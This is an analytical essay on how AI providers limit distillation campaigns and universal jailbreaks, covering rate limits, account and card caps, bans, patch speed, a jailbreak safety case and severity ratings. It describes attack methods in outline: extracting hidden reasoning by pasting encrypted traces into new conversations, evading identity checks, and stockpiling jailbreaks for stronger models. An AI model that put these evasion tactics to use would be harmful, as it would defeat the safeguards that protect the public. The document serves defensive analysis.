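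Tighter limits can hurt honest customers much more than they hurt a well-funded attacker. If a provider cut the daily limit from 100 answers per account to ten, an attacker collecting 100,000 answers in ten days would need 1,000 accounts instead of 100. At about $20 for a month of ChatGPT Plus, the attacker's bill would rise from $2,000 to $20,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. An honest customer who had been using all 100 answers a day would lose 90 of them.

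### Limiting the number of accounts

Reducing m barely affects a person with one account. In early November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts can share a device or a payment card. The stated aim was to stop people combining several cheap subscriptions to get a larger allowance. *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), by the German IT firm ctsd, reports that OpenAI recognises devices by their technical characteristics, so changing browsers is not enough to get round the limit. OpenAI has not published the thresholds. If it allowed three accounts per card, an attacker with 3,500 accounts would need almost 1,200 cards.

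How much a limit per card helps depends on how easily the attacker can get more cards. Shared payment methods helped connect DeepSeek's accounts in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in February, so such a limit might have slowed that campaign. Alibaba's first group of accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections, which are much easier to get in bulk.

A provider that can link accounts by their behaviour could also give the group one shared request budget, as card companies count payment attempts across many shops. If Anthropic had recognised Moonshot's 5,380 accounts as one group, it could have limited them to 100 requests a day in total, and sending 100,000 requests would have taken almost three years. An unrelated user wrongly added to the group would get fewer answers but keep their account.

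Identity checks make each additional account harder to get. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. If each person can verify only one account, m depends on how many people the attacker can recruit or impersonate. But resellers already use false identities, and thieves use stolen API keys. An attacker who needs 24 answers may also need only one account, which they can verify under their own name, though having to do so may deter them.

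Providers can also ban linked accounts together. OpenAI published its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, OpenAI removes whole networks at once and bans thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week.

Honest users may lose access in such sweeps. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes a wave of complaints about account bans on 8 November. Many of the banned users had shared subscriptions or resold access, but others said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared. The article also mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI had earlier banned by mistake and who waited 11 days to get the account back.

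### Making each answer less useful

Providers can also reduce what an attacker gains from each request. In the campaign that OpenAI stopped in July, the attackers tried to extract the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text.

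OpenAI later tested its new defences with six AI models acting as attackers. 新智元 reports that their success rate in extracting reasoning from the previous turn of a conversation fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current turn, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. With the previous-turn drop, an attacker would need 270 times as many requests to collect the same amount of reasoning. To get the same effect from a rate limit, OpenAI would have to cut a limit of 100 requests a day per account to about one request every 2.7 days.

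Real attackers may find methods that the six models did not, and answers remain useful for training even without the full reasoning. In another OpenAI experiment, a model trained on complete reasoning generally beat one trained on summaries and final answers in hacking tests. But after both had some further training, the model trained on summaries and final answers did better when the two had little computing power for each problem.

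Still, Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, because the safeguards made its answers less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, where they thought the safeguards were weaker.

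## How fast must a jailbreak be patched for risk to stay acceptable?

Bans and rate limits act on particular accounts, but a universal jailbreak that somebody posts online works for everyone who copies it. Its exposure window W runs from the first harmful answer anyone gets with it until a patch takes effect, however quickly the provider bans each person who uses it. Suppose n people a day pick up the jailbreak and each needs time U to reach uplift. Those who start at least U before the patch succeed, so when W is longer than U, the number who succeed is

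n(W − U).

The table assumes 20 new attackers a day who each need 100 useful answers, and it ignores bans. Some get ten answers an hour, as in the invented case. Others work on projects that give them only three useful questions to ask a day, so they need about 33 days.

| Patch takes effect after | Successful attackers at 10 answers an hour | Successful attackers at 3 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
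| 1 day | 12 | 0 |
| 10 days | 192 | 0 |
| 30 days | 592 | 0 |
| 90 days | 1,792 | 1,133 |

When every answer does some harm, delaying a patch does even more damage, because the number of people using the jailbreak keeps growing until it is patched. If n people start using it each day, each gets q answers a day, and the patch takes W days, the total number of answers is nqW²/2. With 20 new users a day, each getting ten answers an hour, the total is 2,400 if the patch takes one day and 240,000 if it takes ten. Banning each attacker after 24 hours would cut the ten-day total to about 46,000 if nobody came back. Bans therefore limit the damage from a public jailbreak, even though they don't close it.

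### A safety case built on delay

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked out how a provider could justify a deadline for responding to jailbreaks. Their hypothetical provider must show that its assistant does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold. They consider one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

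The provider first measures how much work it takes to evade its safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real project would need, and paid testers try to get useful answers to them. Each answer is graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). Each tester's results are plotted as an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The testers can use anything a novice could, including other models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the provider, so they have no financial reason to hold back.

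Real bans would interrupt the testers' search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The provider therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds to their score the time they would have needed to replace the account. A separate team finds out how long that takes by looking for ways around the identity checks. If it takes two days, the provider adds ten days to the score of a tester who triggers five bans.

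The provider then converts this delay into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, V the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after investing time t. Then

Risk = aV ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The provider calculates this once for a world without the assistant, using a curve p_none, and once for the assistant with its safeguards, using p_post. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

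To get p_post, the provider starts from p_pre, the curve for an unguarded assistant, and stretches it. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose a novice makes two requests a day with an unguarded assistant, and a guarded one adds a day of evasion to each request. The novice then reaches request number 60 after 90 days instead of 30, so the chance of success after 90 days with the guarded assistant is the same as after 30 days with the unguarded one. The figures below are invented to show the calculation, and they assume a 1 per cent chance of success after two months with an unguarded assistant.

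| Time the novice invests | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.08 | 1.22 | 0.16 |

The assistant adds 1.14 successes per 100 attempts without safeguards and 0.08 with them. The safeguards remove 93 per cent of the added risk because few novices are willing to work long enough to get around them, although no request is impossible.

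The paper's equation for risk without an assistant has a misprint. It contains p_pre, but the definitions make clear that it should contain p_none. With the printed version, the example gives 0.16 − 1.22 = −1.06, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented about one successful attack in every 100 attempts. Even the corrected model can give a negative result if the safeguards take so long to evade that p_post falls below p_none. An attacker in that position would stop using the assistant, so the provider should use whichever curve is higher.

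### Three months to the threshold

Safeguards that held before release may fail afterwards, when many more people attack them. The hypothetical provider therefore keeps its testers working, pays a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has found. If its risk estimate is still rising toward the threshold, it has a "grace period" of one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

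To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue at a faster pace. In the example run, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, because the attempts take so long. A provider that needs one month to respond would have two months to spare.

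The provider needs those two months to notice the problem. The grace period begins when the provider identifies the rising risk, so it corresponds to R, not W. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the provider learns of it, the one-month grace period ends about a week after the risk crosses the threshold.

The three months come from example settings in what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so real providers can't use the figure. Clymer and colleagues also assume that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If publicity doubled the number of attempts and risk rose at a constant rate, the risk would cross the threshold after about six weeks, leaving the provider only two weeks to notice the jailbreak.

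### Three useful answers a day

The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that a novice can use only a fixed number of answers a day. Clymer and colleagues suppose that experts have put the limit at three. Under that limit, a jailbreak that works for 24 hours yields at most three useful answers, so a daily patch looks very safe.

But an attacker can ask questions today that they won't need answered until next month. At ten answers an hour, the script in the invented case would collect 240 before the daily patch, and its owner could use them for as long as the project lasted. Even the beginners in the laboratory trial sent 23 prompts a day. An agent that plans the project could also write most of the questions in advance.

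A provider could test whether stored answers are as good as fresh ones. It could run an uplift trial in which one group gets an unguarded model for a single day and another gets the same number of answers spread over several weeks. If the first group did as well as the second, a 24-hour patch would be too slow. Anthropic's 2025 threat model implies that the first group would do worse.

Other simplifications make the safety case more cautious. For example, testers may answer the easiest requests first, whereas a real project needs particular answers in a particular order. But this added caution doesn't offset the risk from an attacker who needs a jailbreak to work for only one day.

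Clymer and colleagues leave harm that arrives within days as an open question, so their grace period can't be applied to computer intrusions. An attacker may need only three hours to take over a company's cloud systems, and even the daily patch would come too late to protect that company.

### How quickly a patch can be ready

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence on patching speed. The defenders saw one successful example from each of six families of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers trained a classifier on them together with harmless prompts. The jailbreaks' success rate fell more than 240-fold, and the success rate of modified versions that the defenders had not seen fell more than 15-fold. Most of the benefit came from the variations. Across both kinds of test, the average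 success rate was 12 per cent when training only repeated the original examples and about 1.3 per cent when it included the variations.

A 15-fold reduction may still be too small. An attacker who had been getting 30 useful answers an hour would still get two an hour, compared with about three a day after a 240-fold reduction. At two an hour, someone with a modified jailbreak would get 24 answers, the low estimate of k, in 12 hours.

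The experiments used models from 2024, and the researchers chose the modified versions in advance, so nobody was trying to evade the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks against it.

Anthropic repeated the method in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an early version of its classifiers. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, though these attackers, too, had been working against the old classifier. The patch also raised the rate of false alarms, which affect honest users, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on a set of advanced biology questions.

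Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic said that deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness might need weeks or months of work on new defences. The daily patch in the safety case is therefore at the fast end of what Anthropic described. Even if deployment were instant, the slowest build and evaluation would take two hours and 40 minutes, in which an attacker getting ten answers an hour could collect about 27.

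Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If patches take ten days, meeting that limit requires 40 to 90 days between each patch and the next public jailbreak. If patches take one day, it requires only four to nine. Staying within the limit would hinder attackers whose questions arise as they work, because no public jailbreak would be available on most days, but an attacker who already has a full list of questions would only need to wait for a day when one was.

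### How quickly the next jailbreak appears

A patch helps only until attackers find another jailbreak, and in 2026 expert testers often needed just hours to find one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. Without such a check, a provider can't be sure that releasing a patch ended the exposure.

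CNAS also cites Anthropic's report that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, so it evidently considered this one narrower.

OpenAI's next models did no better against the same testers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, unlike many jailbreaks Anthropic studied in 2025. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

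These times are shorter than an ordinary attacker would need, because OpenAI let the testers see its exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. But a provider faces far more attackers than testers, and only one attacker has to succeed and publish the result.

If someone needs six hours after every patch to find the next universal jailbreak, and each patch takes 24 hours, a working jailbreak is available 80 per cent of the time. Cutting the patch time to two hours and 40 minutes reduces that to 31 per cent. If patches still took 24 hours, the provider would have to make the search last nine days to reduce it to 10 per cent. Faster patching alone can't make up for safeguards that fail within hours.

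Providers can make jailbreaks take longer to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for some kinds of request, although AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. The effort also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. If a provider gives a single search time for all its safeguards, that figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 for some of them.

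OpenAI tries to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search before releasing GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found worked on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks against the early safeguards and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. That result covers only one jailbreak, and AISI's testers were still finding others. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

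### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a model, the most drastic response available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way to get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique.

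The public could have used the technique for about three days at most, and legitimate customers then lost access to the model for 19 days. Anthropic does not say how much of those 19 days it needed for the patch and how much for talks with the government.

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the reported problems. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including a rival's, and found that they could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no added capability, and leaving the model running during a slower patch would have done little harm. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though it says that US government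 testers called both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Providers also face jailbreak claims that may not be genuine. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on sensitive subjects, but that Anthropic denied the screenshots showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. If a provider treated every such claim as an emergency, it would have less time for the serious ones.

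### Deciding which jailbreaks to patch first

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works for
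- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

These correspond roughly to the quantities that determine how much harm occurs within the window. The first concerns uplift, the third affects how quickly an attacker can get that uplift, and the fourth affects n, the number of people who pick up the jailbreak each day. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that gets a model to find it today would rate zero because ordinary scanners already detect it.

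The total sets a minimum that reviewers can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when no patch will be available soon. This is sensible because a moderately harmful jailbreak that stays open for months can do more damage than a worse one that is patched within a day.

For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The promise covers only the start of the response, and confirming the severity takes time. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. By then much of the harm would have happened, so a provider would need to act on the likely harm instead of waiting to see it.

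CNAS wants the US government to have its own standing process, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The agencies would also collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate them. The government's response would depend on the rating and could range from a patch to identity checks to closing public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful when no patch is ready.

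The CNAS criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or extended work by an agent. Ratings should include depth because an agent can take hundreds of steps in the time it takes to patch a jailbreak. Patching one provider's model also doesn't help if the same jailbreak works on a competitor's, a gap that testing other companies' models would address.

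### Jailbreaks saved for a better model

All these plans start when someone uses or reports a jailbreak. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that capable attackers may save their best jailbreaks for future models, which would make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

The argument rests on a simple calculation. Let v be a jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which models' abilities double, and assume that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. The expected value of waiting w months is then

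2^(−w/v) × (1 + w/τ).

The first factor falls as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work, and the second rises as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time,

w = v/ln 2 − τ,

or no wait at all if the result is negative. With the post's figure of 4.3 months for τ, the results are as follows.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 month | Use it now |
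| 3 months | Use it almost at once |
| 6 months | About 4 months |
| 12 months | About 13 months |

The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, and its author acknowledges that the value of misuse may grow faster or slower than the model assumes. Attackers would also wait less if they needed money immediately or feared that a rival would publish the same jailbreak. Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker was unlikely to keep an effective universal jailbreak private for long, because so many testers and hobbyists were looking for the same weaknesses.

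If some attackers do wait to use a jailbreak, faster patching could encourage them to. An attacker who expects a jailbreak to work for only a day after its first use has a reason to save it for the most capable model. The provider would then face a jailbreak that its earlier tests had missed, soon after a release, when the potential harm is greatest.

To discourage waiting, a provider has to shorten the life of jailbreaks that nobody has used yet. In this model, a half-life below about three months makes waiting pointless. Bounties can help even if the hoarder never sells, because an honest tester may find and report the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one. It also planned to watch black-market prices, since a higher price there would suggest its own offer was too low.
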